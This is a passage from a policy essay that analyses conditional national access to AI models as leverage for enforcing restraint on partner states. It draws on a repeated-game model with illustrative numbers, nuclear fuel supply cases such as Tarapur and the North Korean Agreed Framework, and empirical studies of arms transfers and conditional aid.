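Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a more recent form of this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to develop a few hubs through which most traffic passes, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment messages. The United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European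 and American pressure.

An AI provider can cut off a partner state's API access and can also see what the partner sends through the API. The drafts, budgets and questions that ministries send might reveal the government's plans, including how it meant to negotiate over access. A government might therefore refuse to use a foreign API for sensitive work even if it never expected a cut-off. It would then depend less on the API and lose less if the provider withdrew it.

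### How arbitrary cut-offs weaken the incentive to enforce

The repeated game from the previous section can show how much distrust matters. As before, b is the yearly value of access, c the cost of enforcement, o the outside option, p the chance that shirking leads to a permanent cut-off and δ the weight on next year. Now let q be the chance each year that the provider permanently cuts off a partner that has complied. The partner enforces if

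δp(1 − q)(b − c − o)/(1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ c

The left side is still the expected loss from shirking, which falls as q rises because a partner that may lose its access anyway has less to protect. The table below uses the same invented numbers as before (b = 10, c = 2, o = 4, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5). Its last column gives the present value, to a complying partner, of improving its outside option by 1 a year.

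| Yearly chance of an arbitrary cut-off (q) | Expected loss from shirking | Does the partner enforce? | Value of improving the outside option by 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | Yes | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | Yes | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | Yes | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | No | 8.2 |

At q = 0.2, a partner that complies has a 20% chance of losing access each year and one that shirks has a 60% chance, so complying still helps a partner keep access. Secure access would be worth 40 more than the outside option over the whole future, but access this unreliable is worth only about 14 more. Better inspection cannot make up the difference, because even if the provider caught and punished every case of shirking, a shirking partner's expected loss would be 10.3, well below the original 18.

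The partner stops enforcing when q passes about 44%. The limit is the same for an agreement that might collapse for unrelated reasons, but here the provider controls the risk and can reduce it. The example supports Kydd and McManus's view that assurance is not always needed, since a partner with this much to gain keeps enforcing even when the benefit is fairly unreliable. The limit would be lower if the access were worth less or enforcement cost more.

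Fear of being cut off also gives the partner a reason to spend money on alternatives, so unreliable supply weakens the incentive to enforce later through o as well as immediately through q. If the provider never cuts off a compliant partner, that partner will never use its outside option, so it gains nothing by improving it. At q = 0.2, raising the option from 4 to 6.5 is worth about 16 to the partner, and it might spend that much on its own models or on a second supplier. The expected loss from shirking then drops to 1.9, just below the cost of enforcing, so the partner shirks. With a fully reliable provider, the same improvement would leave the loss at 6.75, and the partner would keep enforcing.

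The model so far ignores Hirschman's painful adjustment. Suppose a cut-off also causes a one-off disruption worth L, such as the cost of rebuilding public services around another model. A partner that intends to comply will sign only if

b − c − o ≥ δqL

At q = 0.2, the partner will refuse to sign if L is above about 22, or slightly more than two years' worth of access. If L were 25 and a partner signed anyway, it would have a stronger reason to enforce than before, because its expected loss would be 8.4 instead of 5.1. Greater dependence therefore makes the threat of withdrawal more effective but also makes partners less willing to sign.

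It also allows hold-up. A partner with L = 25 whose access is otherwise secure gains 4 a year from the deal, so before signing it would have accepted extra burdens worth up to 4 a year. Once dependent, it would accept up to 6.5 a year to avoid a cut-off. The additional 2.5 corresponds to the $2,000 that the press owner could lose to the publisher.

### When the provider will not cut off

A provider can also lose its leverage by being too forgiving. If it is otherwise reliable and detects half of all shirking, it has to cut off only about one detected offender in nine to keep the partner in the example enforcing. If it never cuts off offenders, p is zero and the partner has no reason to comply. Arbitrary cut-offs raise the share it must punish, to about two detected offenders in five at q = 0.2.

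The provider may be unwilling to punish even one in nine. Its companies lose a customer when they withdraw access, and its government may offend an ally that hosts its troops or supplies parts for its chips. Dennis and colleagues observe that leading AI states may share access partly to help their companies win a larger share of emerging markets. If an American provider has that aim, cutting off a partner could hand the business to a Chinese competitor. The partner can see this too, and may feel safer as it spends more on AI.

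Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) explains why threats may be rarest where they would work best. In his theory, both sides consider how often they expect to clash in future. Adversaries expect many conflicts, so a target fears that any concession will strengthen an enemy and encourage further demands, and it resists even when this does it considerable harm. Allies expect fewer conflicts, so they concede more readily. But a state also has less reason to hurt an ally, and will threaten one only when the ally would lose much more than the state itself. Sanctions are therefore most common between adversaries, where they achieve least. Drezner supported the argument with statistics on past sanctions and a study of Russia's economic pressure on other former Soviet republics.

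A provider is likely to give its best models to friendly states. If Drezner is right, those partners would usually yield to a serious threat to cut off access, but the provider would seldom make one. A milder penalty, such as slower service, might therefore be more useful with allies than a cut-off they don't expect. Less friendly partners would find the threat easier to believe, but they would also find it harder to trust that complying would protect their access.

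### The objection that conditional access is coercion

Some critics object to the whole arrangement on moral grounds. They would say that threatening to switch off a service used in another country's hospitals unless that country polices its ports is coercion, even for a good cause. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* (Tech Policy Press) argued that the word "sharing" may conceal dependency, and that poorer countries face growing pressure as they choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

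The usual reply is that a partner which agrees to clear terms has made an exchange. It receives something it had no right to, gives something in return, and could decline without being worse off. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar distinction between offers and threats in his essay *Coercion* (1969). Roughly, an offer leaves a person better off than they would otherwise have been, and a threat leaves them worse off.

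The reply therefore depends on what would otherwise have happened, which a provider can influence. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading AI state could put new controls on technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax them in return for an agreement. The partner would consent, but only to recover part of what the provider had taken away. Refusing also harms a country little before it depends on the access but a great deal afterwards, so its consent at signature cannot justify demands that the provider adds later.

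Clear terms resolve much of this second difficulty. If an agreement lists the enforcement duties and the penalty for neglecting each, a partner knows what it is accepting, and the provider cannot easily present a new demand as part of the original agreement. Even so, partners may become less willing to accept the terms over time. Dennis and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states accepted restrictions for common security. The lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over the decades.

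Consent means most when a partner can leave without serious loss, but a provider may want to prevent that. Dennis and colleagues mention terms that forbid a recipient from developing competing models or require it to use only the provider's cloud services. Such terms strengthen the threat of a cut-off by keeping the partner's outside option poor. A reliable provider needs them less, because its partner will keep enforcing even with a somewhat better outside option. In the example, the partner stops enforcing when its outside option reaches about 7.6 if the provider is fully reliable, but about 6.4 at q = 0.2.

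## Case histories from nuclear fuel and reactor supply

Civil nuclear power is the closest precedent for exchanging AI access for restraint. Since the 1950s a few advanced states have supplied reactors and fuel to countries that promised not to use them for military purposes. A reactor stays in the partner's country for decades, and the engineers who learn to run it keep their knowledge, much as a partner would keep model weights or a chip fab. Fuel is closer to API access, because a reactor uses it up and the supplier can refuse to send more.

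### Tarapur

In August 1963 the United States agreed to help India build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. The American company General Electric made the two reactors, which had a combined output of about 380 megawatts, and the US government offered a loan of up to $80 million. India promised to use the station only for peaceful purposes and to admit inspectors. It could have bought French reactors without inspections, but according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, it preferred the American ones because of the favourable loan.

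The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, reprinted the agreement in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). For 30 years the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, and India would run the station only on fuel the United States supplied. India could hold only one full load of fuel plus what it needed to keep the station running continuously, so it could not stockpile fuel in case of a dispute. If India broke its promises and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and demand its equipment and fuel back.

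The agreement gave India an assurance as well as a threat. An American official told a congressional hearing that it was the first agreement to apply a new policy of guaranteeing foreign operators a long-term supply of fuel (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965). India relied on that guarantee, and stated in the agreement that it accepted restrictions on the reactors only because they would run solely on American fuel.

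In May 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada, not from Tarapur. According to Sarkar's *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* (2019), by the summer of 1976 the US government could no longer deny that American materials might have contributed to the test. The test gave Washington a strong reason to distrust India, but it did not breach the terms that governed Tarapur.

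The U.S. Congress then changed the conditions of supply. The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* allowed nuclear exports to a country without recognised nuclear weapons only if it accepted IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards. The condition applied to licence applications filed more than 18 months after the Act became law, and to any exports due to begin after 24 months. A separate section ended exports to any country that set off a nuclear explosive after the Act took effect, so India's 1974 test did not count. India had agreed to inspections at one power station and now had to open every peaceful site to keep receiving American fuel for that station. To the Indian government this looked like hold-up, but supporters of the Act could reply that the 1974 test had shown that inspecting single plants was inadequate.

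The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed each shipment, the president could overrule the commission, and Congress could overrule the president. In April 1978 the commission split 2–2 over 7,638 kilograms of uranium fuel, and President Jimmy Carter approved the export. In May 1980 the commission refused two more applications, unanimously according to Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Carter approved those too, which totaled 39,718 kilograms, a little under half the amount in the station's first recorded deliveries. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipments, but the Senate allowed them by 48 to 46. Carter had telephoned wavering senators from his plane, according to a newspaper report in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

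Carter wanted India to accept full-scope safeguards, but he argued in his 1978 message to Congress (*Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, American Presidency Project) that refusing the fuel would seriously undermine efforts to persuade it. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he also warned that India might claim that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement and so freed it to reprocess the American fuel it already held. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from used fuel. Every year of supply had added to India's stock of used fuel, so a cut-off endangered restraint that the United States had already obtained.

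Carter was more lenient with Western Europe. He exempted the European Atomic Energy Community from one of the Act's conditions for another year from March 1980, and told congressional leaders that continued cooperation would show that the United States was a reliable energy supplier. India could see that the United States applied the same law less strictly to closer allies.

American fuel supplies ended soon afterwards. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would provide the fuel instead, under the 1963 agreement, and the first French fuel arrived in May 1983. Tarapur stayed open and under inspection, but India did not accept full-scope safeguards. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in 2005 President George W. Bush announced that he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation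 with India* (2011).

Revocable fuel helped secure what India promised in 1963, but neither the threat of a cut-off nor the cut-off itself secured the larger concession that Congress later demanded. In the repeated game, Congress had raised the burden of complying, c, and French supply then brought the outside option, o, close to the value of American fuel, b, so India had little to lose from a cut-off.

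Indian distrust lasted much longer than the shortage. When India and the United States agreed on reprocessing terms in 2010, the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney pointed out in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) that Washington had kept the right to suspend its consent and the fuel supply. He recalled that an earlier suspension had left Tarapur "high and dry". He dated it to the mid-1970s, although Carter was still approving shipments in 1980.

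### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors, a type well suited to producing plutonium. The United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons. They would produce about 2,000 megawatts in total, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was finished, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. KEDO, a consortium led by the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, supplied the oil and was to build the reactors.

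The agreement combined a revocable benefit with a large transfer at the end. North Korea would receive oil for each year of the freeze, and reactors in return for harder steps. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, North Korea had to comply fully with IAEA inspections only once a significant part of the reactor project was complete. This resembles the advice to deliver in stages and keep something valuable in reserve.

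The provider fell behind schedule. By late 2002, observers generally did not expect the reactors until well after 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The yearly cost of the oil had risen from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million, and successive US administrations had trouble finding the money each year. North Korea therefore had reason to doubt that it would ever receive the reactors, which were the larger reward.

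In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, a second route to a bomb. KEDO decided in November to suspend oil shipments from December. By mid-January 2003 North Korea had reopened the frozen plants, expelled the IAEA's monitors and withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) (Congressional Research Service, 2003). KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

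The Bush administration treated the enrichment programme as a breach. The agreement dealt mainly with the graphite reactors, but North Korea had also promised to take steps towards a joint declaration with the South on keeping the peninsula free of nuclear weapons. Each side could accuse the other of not doing what it had promised.

North Korea had an outside option even without another oil supplier. The freeze had left its plutonium plants standing, so it could end its restraint about as quickly as KEDO could stop the oil. The cut-off did not end the enrichment programme, and it removed the reward for the part of the deal North Korea was still keeping. But continuing full deliveries would have rewarded a breach. A partial reduction in oil might have kept the monitors in place, though nobody can know whether North Korea would have accepted it.

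North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years while oil deliveries continued, which suggests that a continuing benefit can sustain restraint that inspectors can see. The deliveries did not prevent a secret programme elsewhere. A partner state with AI access could likewise keep making well-publicised chip seizures at its main airport while other chips left through another port. If the provider then cut off access, the partner could stop inspecting cargo at the airport as well.

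### South Korea and Taiwan

American pressure was more successful against two allies that depended on the United States for their defence. In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior South Korean defence planners wanted the ability to build nuclear weapons. The embassy linked this partly to South Korea's growing doubts about American protection, in a telegram described in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017). South Korea was negotiating with France to buy a small reprocessing plant that American officials believed could produce enough plutonium for several bombs a year.

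The United States could withhold financing and nuclear fuel from South Korea. Seoul had asked for a $132 million loan from the US Export-Import Bank and another $117 million in credits and guarantees to buy its second American power reactor, according to a declassified memorandum held by the National Security Archive. The first fuel shipment for its first American reactor, Kori-1, also needed an export licence. In 1975, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* described a plan to tell Seoul that its reprocessing project could jeopardise this help. Lodal and Elliott noted in a later options paper that such an approach would use America's "special leverage" but might antagonise the Koreans.

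Congress made the threat easier to believe. Members had already postponed hearings on the loan, according to a State Department cable, so American diplomats could present the loan's rejection as likely unless South Korea helped them prevent it. The loan "may well be disapproved" unless Seoul resolved the concerns about reprocessing, according to a cable in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Divided authority in Washington strengthened this threat, although it made it harder to promise India a steady supply of fuel.

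According to The Korea Times (2008), the American ambassador demanded on 25 September 1975 that Seoul give up the French plant, and said it could still have a reactor from Canada if it did. Seoul resisted, asking why it should not have what other countries already had. In November, Habib and Lord (1975) reported to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* that Seoul had told the French it would go ahead. President Park Chung Hee ended the negotiations with France in January 1976. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, he suspended the whole weapons programme that December under intense American pressure.

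South Korea broke no agreement by ordering the reprocessing plant. It had ratified the NPT in 1975, and the treaty allows reprocessing under inspection. The United States acted on suspicion before South Korea could make plutonium, and its threat of a cut-off worked without being carried out. South Korea also had poor alternatives, because the other suppliers cooperated with Washington. Canadian and French help was necessary to stop the project, according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. At Tarapur, by contrast, France replaced the American supply.

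It is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the loan and fuel and how much from South Korea's need for American troops. Fear of losing American protection had encouraged South Korea to start the weapons programme. Some work continued after 1976, partly because the United States planned to withdraw its nuclear weapons and an infantry division. Threatening to abandon an ally may make it give up one project but also give it a stronger reason to start another in secret.

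Taiwan depended on the United States at least as much and tested the limits more often. IAEA inspectors discovered attempts to make weapons-grade plutonium and enrich uranium. *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (The Diplomat, 2016) reports that Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, pledged in September 1976 not to develop reprocessing facilities, but that in 1977 inspectors detected an attempt to use spent fuel outside a research reactor in violation of safeguards. The Taipei Times (2007) reported that in April 1977 Taiwan closed a heavy-water reactor project and a laboratory for handling highly radioactive material.

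In Taiwan's case, a breach triggered the pressure, and Taiwan had no comparable protector to turn to. Even so, American officials had to press it in secret in 1976, 1977 and 1978. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes how Taiwan kept Washington unsure whether it had stopped. Burr (2007) called the campaign successful but saw little evidence in it that the United States could quickly do the same with Iran. Pressure on a dependent ally had required years of attention and inspectors on site.

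### What researchers have concluded about supply and restraint

After India's 1974 test, most major suppliers offered nuclear assistance only to countries that joined nonproliferation agreements. Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, studied how states decided whether to join and found that the technology was an effective inducement. Joining the NPT, the most important of these agreements, made any later attempt to build weapons harder. The study is good evidence that supply can persuade states to sign a treaty, but a state that has signed may still make only a half-hearted effort to search for smuggled goods for decades.

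Supplying the technology also carried a risk of proliferation. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used statistics on civil nuclear cooperation to argue that assistance makes recipients more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them, even when the help seems harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Gibbons thinks such research understates how much the offer of assistance has done for restraint. Both could be right, because the same offer might bring many states under inspection and give a few of them the skills to build a bomb. Fuhrmann's result supports the safety argument for providing API access rather than transferring weights.

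Some suppliers may still transfer dangerous technology. In *Exporting the Bomb*, a study of who provides the most sensitive nuclear assistance, Kroenig found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most and that the data did not support economic explanations. A provider that declines to share model weights therefore cannot assume that a rival will also decline, even if the rival doesn't need the money.

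The cut-offs at Tarapur and in North Korea failed, but such threats may still deter other states. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that leaders consider the risk of American sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible through legislation, states that depend heavily on the United States have mostly not started one. The states that go ahead and get punished have little to lose, and sanctions have failed to stop their programmes. Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed therefore leaves out the cases in which the threat worked.

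Miller found that dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the new policy began. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) also found, from case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan, that a credible threat can halt an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. An AI provider should therefore state its penalties early and clearly. It might then cut off very few partners, most of which could manage without its models.

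Scholars disagree about what made allies accept nuclear restraint. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) uses West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969 to argue that promises of protection may not be enough, and that the protector may also have to threaten to withdraw its forces. Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance*, which covers West Germany, Japan and South Korea, gives coercion a smaller role. Economic or technological reliance works better as leverage when the ally also depends on the protector for its security, according to the summary in HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*. Lanoszka's view is more encouraging for using AI access as leverage, because access creates technological reliance, but it gives less support for using it on partners that do not rely on the provider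 for defence.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Model weights do not run out as fuel does, so a partner that holds them is like a country with a reactor that never needs refuelling, although the partner still has to buy chips and electricity. A partner with API access has neither the reactor nor the fuel, and the supplier can cut it off within minutes. By contrast, India's Tarapur plant could burn the fuel it already held while governments looked for another supplier. The speed of an API cut-off makes the threat stronger and a mistaken or unfair cut-off more damaging, so a partner that depends on an API needs assurance of supply more than India did.

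Because reactors last for decades, a country that bought one needed to secure suitable fuel for just as long, which is why India wanted a 30-year agreement. Models fall behind within months, so an AI partner may want only a year or two of access to a particular model, followed by its successor. The provider can then review the partner's record more often and reward a good one with a better model. It also has more chances to add demands, as Congress did to the Tarapur agreement after 15 years.

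Reactor fuel was largely standard and had several suppliers, so French uranium could replace American uranium. A rival's AI model may be noticeably worse, which would give the provider more leverage than the United States had over Tarapur. On the other hand, anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas no government gives reactor fuel to anyone who wants it. Nuclear suppliers also coordinated their policies. The United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on common rules, as a direct response to India's nuclear test.

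That coordination has become harder to maintain. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) noted that other suppliers offered fuel services without Washington's strict conditions, and that there was little desire to damage alliances by coercing friends. It suggested instead offering an ally political, economic and military aid to give up a sensitive programme. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to be less able to make and uphold nonproliferation deals, and to have to "pay more" for the ones it gets. An AI provider with close competitors would likewise have to offer partner states increasingly more to enforce AI restraint.

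India, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan also had different duties from those an AI partner would have. They mainly had to limit their own nuclear work, and inspectors could count fuel rods or see whether a reactor was running. An AI partner would have to police private companies and smugglers, and lapses in that work are much harder to detect. A provider would therefore often know less about its partner's compliance than the United States knew about Taiwan's laboratories.

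## Statistical studies of arms supply and conditional aid

The nuclear cases show that a supplier's threat can change a state's policy, but they are too few to show how often it does. Researchers have tried to estimate this from records of arms deals, aid payments and loans. Arms resemble exported chips, because the buyer keeps what has arrived but may want later deliveries. Aid paid in stages is closer to API access, since the donor can withhold the next payment.

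### How often arms have bought influence

In *Arms as Influence*, Sislin (1994) collected 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to influence other states through arms supply. He classed each attempt as a success or a failure and tested 16 possible explanations with a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. *Risky Business*, published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that wants the country to sell fewer arms, reports that 80 of the attempts, or 42%, succeeded.

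Cato considers even this figure too high. In 30 of the 80 successes, the United States was buying something, such as the use of a military base (20 cases) or raw materials (5 cases). Excluding these successes lowers the rate to 31% (50 of 161), but any failed purchases are still counted, which would make this rate too low. The base deals are relevant here because a provider that trades AI access for enforcement is also buying something. They suggest that such purchases can work when the buyer can easily see whether the other side is delivering. The United States can easily tell whether an air base is open to its planes, but customs work is hard to observe.

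Sislin found that attempts at influence succeeded more often when the United States offered promises or rewards, when it wanted a change in foreign policy, and when the recipient had a civilian government. They also succeeded more often when the United States supplied more of the recipient's arms, and in the first half of the Cold War, when American power was greater. The supply result fits the repeated game, in which a partner with a poor outside option has more to lose. The foreign-policy result is less clear for AI, because searching cargo and inspecting data centres serve another state's foreign policy but are also domestic police work that can hurt local businesses.

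One of Cato's examples resembles a bargain over AI restraint. The United States pressed Israel to stop selling military equipment to China. An Israeli official said his country would stop if Washington demanded it, because Washington gave it $2 billion a year in military aid. If the Americans objected to sales to other countries too, he said, "Israel will have no choice but to comply." Yet Cato notes that American pressure has had little effect on Israel's willingness to negotiate a lasting peace with the Palestinians. Israel's dependence on American aid was enough to stop some exports but not to change a policy that mattered more to Israel.

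Sislin's success rate does not tell a provider how likely its own partners are to comply. His list, like a count of the nuclear sanctions Washington imposed, leaves out governments that avoided a dispute because they feared losing supplies. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, examined a similar problem in military crises. States that expect to back down tend to avoid confrontation, so the threats researchers can observe are often aimed at unusually determined opponents. There may also be an opposite bias, because American officials had little reason to make demands that were certain to fail.

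### When the supplier needs the recipient

Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, asked whether military aid makes governments more cooperative in general. They measured cooperation with the United States using events data, which record what governments do to and for one another. They also controlled for how similar each country's preferences already were to those of the United States, so that they would not attribute cooperation to aid when it came from shared preferences.

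Sullivan reports in *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* that American military aid and recipients' cooperation mostly moved in opposite directions from 1990 to 2004. Governments that received aid cooperated less than those that received none. Some countries became more cooperative as their aid rose, but formal allies were less likely to do so. The study's summary gives only the direction of the effect, so a provider could not use it to estimate how much a given amount of aid would raise or lower cooperation.

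When a recipient became more cooperative, its American aid tended to fall in later years, and when it became less cooperative, its aid often rose. In the repeated game, this would be worse than never punishing anyone, because a partner that expects more access after shirking has a reason to shirk even if enforcement is no burden.

Sullivan and her colleagues call their explanation reverse leverage. The United States may rely on a country for oil, intelligence, military bases or troops, and that country may be harder to replace than American arms are. The amount of aid then reflects how much Washington needs the recipient, which can ignore American wishes because it knows that Washington cannot risk ending the aid. Sullivan notes that Pakistan received billions of dollars in military aid and is widely believed to have passed some of it to extremist groups, but that giving aid may have been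 the only way to have any influence there.

Supplying arms can create this dependence. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes how weapons often come with training, maintenance and joint exercises, until the supplier's security seems to depend on the recipient's success. The recipient can then use this shared interest to ask for more. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, found that junior partners often constrain major powers and are particularly good at getting more resources from them. She calls their method "loyalty coercion" because it relies more on rhetoric and symbolic gestures than on material strength. For example, an ally might present the refusal of a weapon as proof that its protector is abandoning it. This reverse leverage adds to the sanctions paradox, in which states rarely threaten the friends most likely to give in.

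Recipients of military aid may overstate their ability to switch suppliers. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) reports that research clearly finds military aid influences partners most effectively when it comes with conditions. Washington seldom imposes them because partners can credibly threaten to turn to other powers. It had more leverage during the Cold War, when partners had few other protectors. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* questions the common assumption that a country denied American arms will simply buy from a rival. Suppliers that overestimate how easily partners can switch give up leverage they could have used. Threats to switch may be more believable with AI, because an office can change to another company's model much faster than an air force can replace its jets.

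The negative relationship between aid and cooperation does not prove that aid makes countries less cooperative. The United States might give the most aid to states that are already uncooperative, and they might have behaved even worse without it. *Bang for the Buck?*, an earlier version of the study by Tessman and Sullivan, used two techniques to address this problem. Simultaneous equations allow aid and cooperation to affect each other. Heckman selection models first estimate which countries receive aid, then correct the results for that selection. The negative effect remained, with limited exceptions. But these corrections work best with a factor that influences whether a country gets aid but not how it behaves, and such factors are rare in foreign policy.

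Later work suggests that the kind of weapon also matters. Sadykova's master's thesis, *Do Arms Have Influence?* (2016), measured arms transfers by the weapons' technical characteristics instead of their price. Transfers of aircraft, especially transport planes, were associated with greater cooperation, but she did not find this for every category of arms. Measuring transfers only by dollar value may therefore miss some successes.

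### Why donors pay for reforms that do not happen

From the 1980s the World Bank made structural adjustment loans to governments that promised economic reforms, such as lower deficits or a devalued currency. It paid these loans in instalments, called tranches, which it was supposed to release only when the borrower had met the loan's conditions. It might pay out a third of a three-year loan each year.

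The Bank often released the money anyway. The economist Ravi Kanbur pointed to Zaire and Senegal, which kept receiving tranches in the 1980s and early 1990s although they continued to break the conditions. He thought only American and French pressure could explain this.

Compassion may also keep donors from carrying out their threats. Svensson's *When is foreign aid policy credible* argues that if donors give according to the needs of the poor, the recipient government has little incentive to improve the lives of the poor. The donor may threaten to stop paying if the government does not reform, but if the government then fails to reform, the donor will not want to punish the people it meant to help. The usual aid contract is therefore time-inconsistent, here on the donor's side.

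In *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done* (2003), Svensson gave a bureaucratic reason for the failure of conditional aid. Most aid organisations decide how much to set aside for each country and only later decide whether to pay it. By then the money has no other use, so the organisation gains little by withholding it, and spending the budget has become a goal in itself. In data from about 200 adjustment programmes, payments did not depend on how hard recipients had tried to reform, which supported this account.

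In *The political economy of conditionality*, Kilby (2009) tested whether American interests also affected payments to 97 countries that had adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. He counted a country as a friend of the United States in any year when it voted with Washington more often on the UN votes that the State Department called important than on UN votes in general. He took this difference as a sign that the government was making concessions. By this generous definition, 87% of his observations were of friends.

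In the working-paper version of the study, Kilby estimates that when inflation rose by 20 percentage points in a country that was not a friend, the Bank's yearly payments were about $16 million lower, or 13% of a typical $119 million. Non-friends that did not devalue their currency received about $9 million less than those that devalued by the average amount. For friends, neither inflation nor devaluation had any clear effect on payments. This difference between friends and non-friends appeared both before and after 1995, although in the later years friends that failed to devalue faced a reduced penalty. The difference disappeared when countries had no adjustment loans, as one would expect if it came from how the Bank applied its conditions.

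Kilby could not see the conditions of each loan or how much of it the Bank paid out, so he used total payments to each country. Inflation can also rise for reasons that a government does not control. The Bank might have set easier conditions for America's friends, though Kilby doubted that this could explain the whole difference. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (2020) supports him, because it found that loan conditions varied a lot over time but not between borrowers. The Bank seems to have set similar conditions for all borrowers but enforced them against only some.

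International Monetary Fund lending to governments in financial trouble shows a similar pattern. In Africa, the Fund suspended programmes for less time if the country was important to the United States, France or Britain, according to work by Randall Stone that Kilby cites. As in the repeated game, short suspensions may be too weak to deter shirking.

These studies show when lenders punished borrowers, but not whether punishment produced reform. A small set of cases from the Reagan administration suggests that it may not. From 1986 the administration monitored how aid recipients voted at the United Nations, and in roughly 20 cases in 1987 and 1988 it cut aid to countries that it thought had opposed the United States too often. According to Cato, researchers found no connection between these changes in aid and how the countries voted. Governments may have had more reason to resist pressure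 over UN votes than they would over cargo inspections, because the votes are public and a government that changes its vote after a threat may look like an American puppet.

### Paying other states to police their own territory

Counterterrorism aid is a better comparison with AI enforcement than aid tied to UN votes, because the recipient has to find and stop people on its own territory, often for another state's benefit. A customs service that neglects its work may also need years to improve, whereas a foreign minister can change a UN vote in a day.

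Such aid can give a government a reason to prolong the threat. After the United States reduced its aid to Yemen in 2005, President Ali Abdullah Saleh probably concluded that without a threat from Al-Qaeda his country would be "just another poor country", according to Political Violence at Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015). The article interprets a series of mysterious prison escapes and amnesties for Al-Qaeda leaders partly as attempts to attract more aid. A partner that receives AI access for as long as chip smuggling remains a problem would have a similar reason not to end the smuggling. A provider could reduce this danger by promising to continue access if smuggling falls.

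*US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, and Incentives for Counterterrorism Cooperation* argues that aid can succeed in some countries but backfire in those with more pressing priorities, such as a rivalry with another state. A partner that fears a neighbour might likewise use AI access to strengthen its army and give little attention to chip smuggling. API access would at least let the provider watch for some military uses.

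In newer work, researchers agree that military aid and security cooperation often move in opposite directions, but disagree about what this means. Brekhov (2026), in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions*, calls the pattern a puzzle and uses a repeated game to show that it need not be a sign of failure. When two countries have conflicting interests, their best available agreement may involve the recipient diverting some of the aid to its own purposes. The examples are American aid to Pakistan and Yemen after 2001. On this view, an AI provider should expect some shirking even under a good agreement, and cutting off every partner that falls short could reduce enforcement overall.

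Pascoe (2026), in *Foreign aid and transnational terrorism*, is more optimistic. His model treats foreign aid as an informal way to enforce UN counterterrorism conventions, similar to the proposal to use AI access to enforce restraint. He found that countries received more aid after ratifying these conventions and that the aid became more effective against terrorism. States that ratify may already be more willing to act, so ratification may not explain all of these changes. Still, a written list of duties could help a provider judge whether it is getting anything in return for its aid.

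### Giving the provider a reason to withhold access

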